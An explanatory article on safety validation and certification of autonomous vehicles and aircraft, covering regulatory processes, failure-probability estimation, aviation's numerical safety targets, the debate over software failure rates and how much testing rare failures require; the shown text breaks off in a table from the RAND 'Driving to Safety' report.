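# Safety validation and failure probability estimation in the certification of autonomous systems

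## What certification decides and what safety validation measures

Certification is a formal finding that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. This finding has become harder to make for autonomous systems, which sense their surroundings and act without a person in continuous control. Software now does much of what a pilot or driver used to do, and much of that software comes from machine learning, so no engineer wrote the rules it follows. Someone still has to judge how often such a system will fail dangerously, and safety validation is the branch of engineering that tries to supply the evidence. Engineers in this field test whether a system behaves safely in the environment where it will work. They do this mostly in simulation, by finding failures and estimating how likely they are.

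Safety validation estimates how often a system fails, and certification decides whether that rate is acceptable. For example, an engineer can estimate how often a landing system will miss the runway, but whoever approves the system decides whether that is rare enough and whether to trust the estimate. Who gives that approval depends on the kind of vehicle and the country.

### Who applies and who decides

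In aviation, a manufacturer applies to a government authority, which decides whether to certify the design. In the US this authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The applicant first briefs the FAA on the design. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules the design must satisfy, and can add special conditions. Next, the applicant drafts certification plans, which specify the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will demonstrate compliance with each regulation. The FAA must find these methods technically sound, so this step determines whether a simulated failure rate is admissible as evidence. Building, ground tests and flight tests follow. The FAA then issues a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which approves the manufacturer's ability to reproduce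 it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) splits the work in much the same way. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes a process in which the applicant demonstrates compliance and the agency's experts examine that demonstration in a level of detail that depends on the risk. The experts read, question and witness part of the applicant's work rather than redo it, over a period that is set at five years for large aircraft and can run longer.

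Approval applies to a specific design. On 30 September 2026 the FAA approved Garmin Autoland, a system that can land an aircraft without a pilot's help, for one turboprop model, the Epic E1000 AX. According to Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*, the decision activated the system on aircraft already delivered as well as future ones. According to GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*, a type certificate, which approves a design, does not authorise anyone to fly; that takes a separate airworthiness certificate. The division is roughly similar on roads, where the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles leave member states free to regulate how those vehicles circulate in traffic.

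The European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* contrasts two routes by which road vehicles reach the market. Under type approval, the EU system, an authority verifies that a vehicle complies with the standards before the manufacturer may sell it. The US uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares compliance itself and the federal road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issues no approvals. NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026) states that the manufacturer is legally required to exercise "reasonable care" when it certifies. NHTSA enforces the standards after certification through its own compliance tests, which it has run since 1968, and civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation.

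In the US, companies self-certify driverless cars against federal safety standards, but ETSC lists none specific to automated driving systems. A company therefore certifies things such as the car's lamps, tyres and seat belts, but makes no federal declaration about how well the car drives. This may change, because *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, published by the US Department of Transportation in September 2026, announced plans for the first safety standards on the competency of automated vehicles.

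An international route is also close to opening. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. They require a manufacturer to show, through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, that its system drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum placed identical rules in two treaties. The 1958 agreement lets a manufacturer from one member country sell its autonomous vehicles in the others without further controls, while the 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China used, provides for no such recognition, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. The 1958 version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July 2026, and the regulation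 stands unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Much will depend on the quality of a manufacturer's evidence, because the regulation's drafters chose to rely more on a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough) and on monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record.

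### What counts as a failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines verification as proving that a system meets its requirements, and validation as ensuring that it fulfils its intended purpose in the environment where it operates. The two differ because the requirements themselves may be wrong or incomplete. Suppose a company requires its runway detector to find the runway in 999 of 1,000 test images, and the detector does. The company has verified that requirement, but if none of the images showed a snow-covered runway, the detector may still fail when there is snow on the runway.

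In safety validation, a failure is any violation of a stated safety requirement. The requirement usually concerns both the system and its surroundings. For example, Corso and colleagues give the requirement that two aircraft never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Inspecting one aircraft isn't enough to determine whether this requirement holds, because it depends on what the other aircraft does.

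This usage differs from the everyday one, in which a failure is a broken part. A component failure happens when a part stops meeting its specification, such as when a sensor goes dead or an actuator jams. A system hazard is a condition of the whole system in its surroundings that can lead to harm. Either can occur without the other. A dead sensor with two healthy backups may endanger nobody, while a driverless car can block a fire engine even when all its sensors and brakes work. US officials have urged developers to stop driverless vehicles from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Testing can expose implementation bugs, missing requirements, and behaviour that emerges only when subcomponents interact, according to a review by the Stanford AI Lab. A calculation that combines the chances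 of individual parts breaking will miss most problems of the last two kinds.

A claim about failure must also specify the conditions it covers. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. The same idea applies to aircraft. The system should not operate outside its domain, and a failure rate measured inside the domain does not show how often the system would fail elsewhere.

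### Three tasks and one integral

Within the domain, testers vary what the system does not control, such as the weather, sensor noise and the behaviour of other traffic. Let x be one complete set of these inputs. For a system that acts over time, x is a sequence of disturbances, one for each moment of the encounter. Let f(x) equal 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The operational model, p(x), describes how likely each x is in service. Engineers build it from data, expert judgement or both.

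Safety validation has three tasks, and these symbols define all of them. Falsification is the search for any x at all with f(x) = 1, and it makes no use of p(x). Most-likely failure analysis looks among all the failing inputs for the one with the largest p(x). Failure probability estimation counts every failing input, weighted by how likely it is:

P(fail) = ∫ p(x) f(x) dx

Here p(x) dx is the probability that conditions in service fall in a tiny region around x. Multiplying by f(x) keeps only the regions where the system fails, and the integral adds up their probabilities over the whole operating domain. If x describes one landing, the result is the probability of failure per landing.

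In an invented example, an automatic landing system operates in three kinds of weather, so the integral in the formula becomes a sum.

| Weather | Share of landings | Failure rate in that weather | Contribution to P(fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 |
| Fog | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000100 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.000118 |

The failure rates in the third column lie between 0 and 1 because weather is only part of x. Foggy landings also differ in wind, light and sensor noise, so f is 1 for some and 0 for others, and the failure rate for fog is the average of f over all foggy landings. Multiplying each rate by its share of landings and adding the results gives a failure probability of 0.000118, or about one failure in 8,500 landings. This system would fall far short of aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.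 Fog occurs in 1 per cent of landings but accounts for 85 per cent of the failure probability.

The result of that sum depends heavily on the operational model, so a failure probability means little if it is quoted without one. If the same aircraft, with the same software, moves to a coast where 3 per cent of landings are in fog and 88 per cent in clear weather, the figure rises to about one in 3,100. Excluding fog from the operational design domain lowers the figure to about one in 55,000, provided that the aircraft or its operator can reliably tell fog from haze and stay out of it.

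For the same reason, a list of failures cannot replace a probability. If a tester ran equal numbers of landings in each kind of weather, about one run in 300 would fail, nearly thirty times the rate in service, because a third of the tests would take place in fog. A falsification search distorts the picture further because it is designed to seek out failures. It might return fifty crashes that each need a coincidence nobody will see in a century, or two that will happen every month, and an authority cannot tell which from the length of the list.

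The most likely failure is also a poor guide to the total risk. Suppose all the clear-weather failures in the table come from one event, low sun at a particular angle, with a probability of nine in a million. Suppose the fog failures are spread over a thousand different combinations of wind and visibility, each with a probability of one in ten million. The low-sun failure is then ninety times as likely as any single fog failure, but fixing it alone would remove less than 8 per cent of the risk.

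A failure probability such as 0.000118, however, doesn't tell engineers which conditions, such as fog, cause the failures. They need actual failing cases to replay and diagnose before building the next version of the system, and the Stanford AI Lab counts this among the main uses of testing. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, argue that estimating the probability can also achieve falsification and identify the most likely failure. The estimation produces a distribution of failures; any one of them completes the falsification task, and the one with the highest p(x) is the most likely failure. That seems right as long as the method finds failures and records them. If a run of random tests finds none, engineers have no cases to study, and the certification authority has, at best, an upper limit on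 the failure probability.

### Why testers usually work from outside the system

The strongest evidence would be a proof that f(x) = 0 for every x in the domain. Formal verification methods represent the system as a mathematical model and either find a failure or prove that none exists. They are white-box methods, because they use knowledge of the system's internals, and they work well on systems small enough to analyse.

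The main difficulty with formal methods is scale, because they have to cover every possible execution, and the number of executions grows very quickly with the size of the system. Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for such techniques, and Moss and colleagues still described scaling to large networks as a challenge in 2023. Full driving or flight software is even harder to verify, because it joins several such networks to conventional code and a physical vehicle. The proof would also need a mathematical model of the surroundings. Proving that a car never hits a pedestrian, for example, would require a model of pedestrians and road conditions, but nobody has an exact model of how people step off kerbs or of how wet tarmac looks to a camera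 at dusk. A proof about a simplified world is valuable, but the real system could still fail because of something the simplification leaves out.

In black-box testing, the tester uses only the system's inputs and outputs. Moss and colleagues' runway detector is an example. The tester chooses the aircraft's glide slope angle and distance from the runway, a simulator renders the camera's view, and the neural network either detects the runway or misses it. The same method would work on any other detector. Black-box testing also suits outside assessors, because a company can submit its system without handing over the code. The Stanford AI Lab describes one study in which researchers found failures of an aircraft collision avoidance system without seeing the simulator's state. They controlled the simulator only through the seed of its random number generator.

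The drawback of black-box testing is that it can't establish with certainty that a system has no failures. A test that finds a failure is conclusive because anyone can replay it, but finding none only raises confidence. The Stanford AI Lab listed the question of how much it does so among the problems that still needed research.

That question is hard to answer because there are many input dimensions and each simulation is slow, and these two problems compound each other. Testing every combination of ten values per input takes 100 runs for two inputs and 10²⁰ for twenty, and a one-minute disturbance sequence can easily contain hundreds of inputs. A realistic run may also have to render camera images, model the vehicle's motion and execute the full software. At one minute per run, random testing of the landing system in the table would find a failure about once every six days of computing,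 and an authority would only approve a system that fails far less often.

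## Numerical safety targets and the treatment of software

An authority needs a limit to decide whether a failure is rare enough. Civil aviation has the most explicit limits. Engineers used to judge aircraft systems by assuming that any one part would fail and showing that the aircraft would survive. As designers added more safety-critical systems, many of them interdependent, this method was no longer enough to determine how much backup was needed. In 1982 the FAA therefore began assigning probabilities to system failures, so that the growing number of critical systems would not make a catastrophic accident more likely.

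The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large passenger aircraft, gives the current figures. The underlying regulation uses only words, such as "extremely improbable", and the circular assigns numbers to them. The circular describes one acceptable way to comply and is not legally binding. In it, "failure" means that a part no longer works as intended, while "failure condition" means the resulting effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it. A failure condition is therefore closer to what safety validation engineers call a failure. The FAA allows lower probabilities for failure conditions with more severe effects.

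| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less |
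| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

These limits are approximate. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, a result up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" it, because data on component failures are rarely precise.

The figures are averages over the flying hours of a whole fleet, but the FAA limits which conditions an applicant may average over. If a failure condition can arise only during landing, its probability per landing counts as its probability per hour, however long the flight. An applicant should also usually assume that the aircraft will meet any discrete condition it is designed for, such as landing in very low visibility. The invented landing system failed on 0.000118 of all landings and on 0.01 of landings in fog. If its manufacturer designed it for fog, the FAA would judge it on the second figure,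 which is about 85 times higher. For some other conditions, the circular in effect provides a small, official operational model by listing accepted probabilities, such as one flight in 100 for a headwind above 25 knots during take-off and landing.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic limit dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. They roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of these accidents, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them:

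10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

All three inputs are rough, and two of them may not hold for an autonomous aircraft. The 10 per cent share describes aircraft with pilots, whose mistakes were not counted as system failures. If a system takes over the pilot's decisions, its mistakes would count. Automating those decisions may also create new catastrophic failure conditions, and an aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a combined failure rate equal to the 1960s accident rate from all causes.

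The limit is also less strict when summed over a fleet's flight hours and failure conditions. Over 100 million flight hours, one failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur 0.1 times on average, which fits the FAA's description of an event not expected in the life of an aircraft type. A hundred such conditions would cause ten catastrophes on average. The FAA does not treat the figures as accident-rate goals. It defends them on the grounds that aircraft designed with them, together with backup systems and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe. That record supports the practice as a whole, but it gives much less support for applying 10⁻⁹ alone to a different kind of machine.

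### Multiplying small probabilities

Nobody can test a system for a billion hours before approving it, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. One common tool is the fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition down to the combinations of part failures that could cause it. If two parts must both fail, engineers multiply their failure probabilities, provided the failures are independent. If either failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when both are small.

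Suppose an aircraft loses its height information only if two separate channels fail during the same one-hour flight. Each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the crew checks that both work before take-off. The probability of losing both is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is one-tenth of the limit for catastrophic failures, and the engineer only needed to show a rate of one in 100,000, which service records can do.

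Now suppose both channels share a power supply that fails with probability 10⁻⁷ per hour. Losing either the supply or both channels is enough to cause the failure condition, so the total becomes

10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.001 × 10⁻⁷

The result is 100 times the limit. The shared supply accounts for 99.9 per cent of the total, so making each channel ten times more reliable would barely change it. Engineers call the power supply a common cause, but a common cause need not be a physical part. The FAA asks applicants to look for fires, leaking fluids and bird strikes that could disable several systems at once, and for shared mistakes in specification, design or maintenance.

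A hidden failure can also raise the probability of losing both channels. If the second channel can fail silently and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, the probability that it has already failed approaches 10⁻⁵ × 1,000, or one in 100, by the end of that interval. Multiplying this by the first channel's failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour gives 10⁻⁷ per hour again.

This design would not comply even if its power supply failed only once in a trillion hours, because the regulation does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic failure condition, whatever its probability. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. There is a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable person would agree simply could not happen, but applicants may not use a probability to argue for it. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is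 also not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. The FAA says that meeting the numerical targets provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

### Why software follows a different route

The failure rates in a fault tree describe physical parts. They should be constant, taken from the period after early manufacturing defects have shown up and before parts wear out. Airlines replace ageing parts before their failure rate climbs. Engineers can estimate the rates from the service history of similar parts.

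Unlike corrosion or cracks in hardware, a software mistake is present in every copy from the first day, and it has no effect until the right input arrives. Two channels running the same program will then fail together, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities does not give the probability that both fail. The FAA defines a mistake in requirements, design or implementation as an "error", which may cause a failure but is not itself one. The circular's cancelled predecessor, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), states more plainly that its methods did not directly apply to software because it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors remaining after development and testing.

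The FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is evidence that a disciplined process has found and corrected errors. The 2024 circular recommends it for complex systems, where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, with rigour that depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. For software, the usual standard is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the industry bodies RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe. It requires developers to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and the code back to the requirements. A reviewer can then find the code behind a given requirement, such as a warning that must sound below a certain height, and any code that no requirement explains.

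The standard assigns software to levels according to the worst failure condition it could contribute to. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives 71 objectives for Level A, where the worst outcome is catastrophic, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. From Level B to Level A, the allowed probability of the failure condition falls by a factor of 100, but the number of objectives rises by only two. Level A also requires more independent checking, but none of these requirements can be converted into a failure rate.

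The standard's drafters warned that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety engineers cannot use rates based on levels as they use hardware rates (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes certifying AI statistically on the aviation model, wrongly attributes the 10⁻⁹ limit to DO-178 itself. The limit applies to failure conditions of the aircraft, and developers who follow DO-178C never demonstrate it for their code.

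DO-178C also contains a short passage on software reliability models. In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, the NASA researcher Holloway (2015) compared it with the 1992 version. The 1992 drafters had hoped to set numerical requirements for software errors but concluded that existing methods were not good enough. They still let an applicant propose a reliability model and justify it to the authority. DO-178C, published in 2011, dropped that permission and states that current methods do not provide "results in which confidence can be placed". Holloway suggested that acceptance of such models may have fallen. The 2011 passage covers only predictions from development data, such as the structure of the code or the rate at which developers find defects. It does not address running the finished software on a large random sample of realistic inputs.

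According to Daniels and Tudor, investigators have attributed no loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under DO-178B or DO-178C and failed to implement its requirements. But development assurance is strongest at verification, and aircraft have crashed because of failures of validation, in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because the requirements delayed its spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing-gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the requirements led the software to push the nose down after one sensor failed.

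### The dispute over software failure rates

Daniels and Tudor argue that software has no failure rate to measure. The usual statistical model treats each run as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure. They give the example of a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. A tester who has watched every earlier run succeed will be very confident in the program just before it fails. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without trouble and then fail on 29 February 2020.

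Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples violate the model's assumptions. A tester must define a trial, including the state in which the program starts. If the program resets its memory before each trial, the counter cannot carry over from one to the next. The date is an input to the second program, so a sample without a leap day does not represent the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, called this omission a textbook mistake rather than a reason to abandon statistics.

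Much of the disagreement disappears once the randomness is attributed to the software's environment. In an earlier exchange with Tudor, Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, suggested speaking of the reliability of the software and its environment as a pair. In the integral for failure probability, the software fixes f(x), and the environment supplies the randomness through p(x). A program therefore has a failure rate only under a stated operational model. On this view, the leap-day example is a serious warning about poor operational models, because nobody can be sure of having listed every input that matters.

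Both sides agree that testing cannot demonstrate 10⁻⁹ per hour before an aircraft enters service, as Butler and Finelli had concluded in 1993. They differ over more modest targets and over what the service record proves. Littlewood and Strigini point to the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, whose main software-based protection system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence, and a separate hard-wired system served as a backup. They also note that Daniels and Tudor's appeal to 30 years of safe flying is itself a loose statistical argument. A rigorous version would have to show that most systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the standard was the reason. Another message in the *Software reliability* thread put the demonstrated rate for critical computers on aircraft such as the A320 at about 10⁻⁸ per hour,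 after hundreds of millions of hours. That rate is very low but still ten times the target, and it became known only through use.

Rushby and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of evidence. They argued that development assurance gives confidence that software contains no dangerous fault at all. Let a be the probability that this is true, and let q be the chance of failure per flight if it is false. The probability of completing n flights without a failure is then

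a + (1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as flights accumulate, but the first does not. If a is 0.99, the software has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing, however long the fleet flies. Test flights guard against the other 1 per cent. About 1,000 of them are too few to support confidence over the 100 million or more flights of a successful type, but they may justify the first six months with a small fleet, whose record then helps to justify the next six. This seems the best available explanation of why it could be reasonable to approve software without a measured failure rate. Its weak point is that nobody observes a directly, and the researchers proposed to estimate it partly by asking certifiers for their judgement.

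There is also a practical reason to estimate the failure probability of software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, considers a fault tree in which a system fails if part C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. Engineers sometimes give the software an implausibly low figure, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C appear to cause almost all system failures. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, A and B fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times the figure for C. Halving C's failure rate would then reduce the total by less than 5 per cent. Even with an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten, the engineers could identify the right part to improve.

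Testing can sometimes provide such estimates. Ashmore calculated that 4.61 million successful tests would support a failure probability of one in a million per run with 99 per cent confidence. A small control algorithm with three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags as inputs has only about 134 million possible inputs, which 32 processor cores could test in under four hours at his team's speed. He did not expect standards to require this, because many programs are too large or run continuously, and the tests do not show whether the requirements are right. Some practitioners already assign failure rates to software. Ellims (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, described entering trial rates in fault trees to see where problems might lie, while accepting that nobody can know the true rate before the software exists.

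### What changes when a component learns

Neural networks weaken the usual case for certifying software without a measured failure rate. Developers can write requirements for the code that runs a network, but the network's behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training. No requirement specifies which patterns of pixels make a runway, so a reviewer cannot trace each weight back to a requirement. Testing every line of code also helps little, since a single image can exercise nearly all of them. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation study that found the link between requirements and implementation in such systems to be "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also cites unpredictable outputs as a cause, but this is less convincing because a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image.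 The difficulty is that nobody can predict that answer from the requirements.

In Rushby and colleagues' formula, *a* is zero if engineers already know that a network makes dangerous mistakes, so only the term that shrinks with use remains. With a failure probability of one in 1,000 per landing, the chance of 1,000 landings without a failure is about 37 per cent. A conventional program that monitors the network and overrides it might restore some confidence in the whole system, but the safety claim would then depend on the monitor.

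A neural network's mistakes are often common enough to count. A runway detector that misses one test image in 1,000 has an error rate that ordinary testing can measure, which is rarely true of flight-control code. But a fault tree can't treat successive misses as independent, because successive images show the same runway in the same weather. If the aircraft loses the runway only after three misses in a row, assuming independence gives a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, which would appear to just meet the catastrophic limit. If snow acts as a common cause and defeats the detector throughout one landing in 10,000, the failure probability is at least 10⁻⁴ per landing, 100,000 times higher.

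Adding a second network may not help in snow if both networks learned from images without it. Daniels and Tudor recount a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which even programs that people had written independently failed on the same tests far more often than expected by chance. Developers of a learned component therefore have to measure failures of the whole system under realistic conditions and state how sure they are of the result. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that an estimated failure rate of 0.003 does not by itself show how confidently anyone can conclude that the true rate exceeds a limit of 0.001.

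## How much testing a rare failure requires

How confident anyone can be in a failure rate depends mainly on how many tests the developers ran and how many of them failed. The simplest case is a series of tests with no failures. Suppose a tester draws n landings independently from the operational model, and the system fails on each with probability p. The chance that all n landings succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean record becomes, so the tester looks for the p at which its chance drops to 5 per cent:

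(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 landings without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.61, which gives Ashmore's figure of 4.61 million tests.

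"95 per cent confidence" here means that a system whose failure rate is at or above the bound would complete the test without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the system is 95 per cent likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

A system that only just meets its target will also usually fail the test. If it fails at a rate of exactly one in a million landings, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 million without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would have to fail only about once in 58 million. A tester can decide in advance to allow one failure, but the test then needs about 4.74 million landings.

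### Measuring the rate

An upper bound is enough to show that a system meets a limit. Comparing two designs, or adding up several failure conditions, takes an actual estimate. The Monte Carlo estimate is the number of failures divided by n. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2006), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Validation of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, give its variance as p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

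√((1 − p)/(pn)) ≈ 1/√(pn)

If each run fails with probability p, the expected number of failures in n runs is pn. The precision of an estimate of p depends on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p runs.

This formula does not depend on the number of inputs, so a simulation with 500 random inputs needs no more runs than one with two if both fail equally often. Random sampling therefore avoids the rapid growth in combinations that makes a grid of test cases impossible, but it needs many runs when failures are rare.

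*Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) shows that a Monte Carlo estimate with too few samples can be far too low or far too high. The true failure probability was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the estimate was repeated 30 times with 4,000 samples each. In 29 of the repeats no failures occurred, so the estimated probability was zero. The other repeat had one failure, which gave an estimate of one in 4,000, about 17 times too high.

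Now suppose each run of a simulator takes 10 seconds.

| Failure probability per run | Aim | Runs | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 95% upper bound, no failures | 3 × 10⁶ | 347 days | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | Estimate with 10% error | 10⁸ | 32 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 95% upper bound, no failures | 3 × 10⁹ | 950 years | 347 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | Estimate with 10% error | 10¹¹ | 32,000 years | 32 years |

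A large company could run the 12-day test, though perhaps not for every software release. At 10⁻⁹, establishing even the upper bound would occupy 1,000 machines for almost a year, and a single failure on the last day would invalidate the result. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often and corrects for the oversampling, can reduce the number of runs.

The formula is also circular, because the tester needs p to decide how many runs to make. Gietelink and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated adaptive cruise control system, which follows the car ahead at a set distance. The car ahead braked to a stop with random force, and the researchers counted a run as unsafe if the time to collision fell below six seconds. The true probability was 0.0363. The Chernoff bound, a general formula that does not depend on p, required 23,026 runs to be 99 per cent sure that the true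 probability exceeded the estimate by no more than 0.01. The researchers instead made a rough first estimate from 2,391 runs and used it to decide how many more they needed, which kept the total below 5,000.

The Chernoff bound is of little use for rare failures because it limits the absolute error. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, a relative error of 10 per cent is an absolute error of 10⁻⁷, and the bound would require about 2 × 10¹⁴ runs, around two million times as many as the Monte Carlo formula gives. Rough first estimates don't work well either, since the first few thousand runs will probably contain no failures.

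### A million years of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a flight-critical system under actual operating conditions. The required failure probability is 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

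These figures are minimums, because a single failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli also thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of the equipment. That limit matters less now because simulated copies of software are cheap. A million of them would shorten the wait to just over a year, but the accuracy of the result would depend on the accuracy of the simulator.

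Butler and Finelli considered several ways around the problem, including the reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the falling failure rate as developers find and fix bugs, then extrapolates it. They applied it to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, a ten-hour mission has 360,000 inputs, so the requirement is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted curve reached this level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

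For the first program, the growth model shortened the test by a factor of about three, but the engineers had to assume that a trend seen over six bugs would continue while the failure probability fell by another eleven orders of magnitude. The trend may not be steady, since a fix can introduce a new bug. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that a growth model alone cannot support a claim about an autonomous vehicle's failure rate, and that each software version needs some road testing of its own.

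Accelerated testing seems more promising, because a computer may be able to process test inputs faster than they arrive in service. Butler and Finelli's formula for the expected time to the first failure is

test time = (time to test one input) × (inputs per mission) ÷ (allowed failure probability per mission)

If each test takes 0.1 seconds, a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days of testing, one that receives an input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that receives an input a minute needs 1,900 years. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, and the tester can't change that rate. Systems that receive inputs less often also tend to do more computing on each one, which makes each test longer, and someone or something must check whether each answer was right. The formula helps explain why statistical testing worked at Sizewell B, where the protection software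 had a much looser failure limit and had to act only on rare demands.

Redundancy does not remove the need for long tests either. Suppose three separately written programs each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the system fails only if at least two fail together. If the programs are independent, the system's failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Butler and Finelli considered a case in which two of them actually fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A century-long test would probably show no joint failures, so the engineers might conclude that the programs are independent when the true rate is more than 300 times higher than they believe. No feasible experiment can show that programs fail together rarely enough, though experiments can show that they do so too often. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on measuring it by experiment, and found neither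 appealing.

### Driving to safety

Road vehicles have a less demanding benchmark. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or 270 times the FAA's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate comparable performance. It converts miles to years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at an average of 25 miles per hour.

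| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no such event in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
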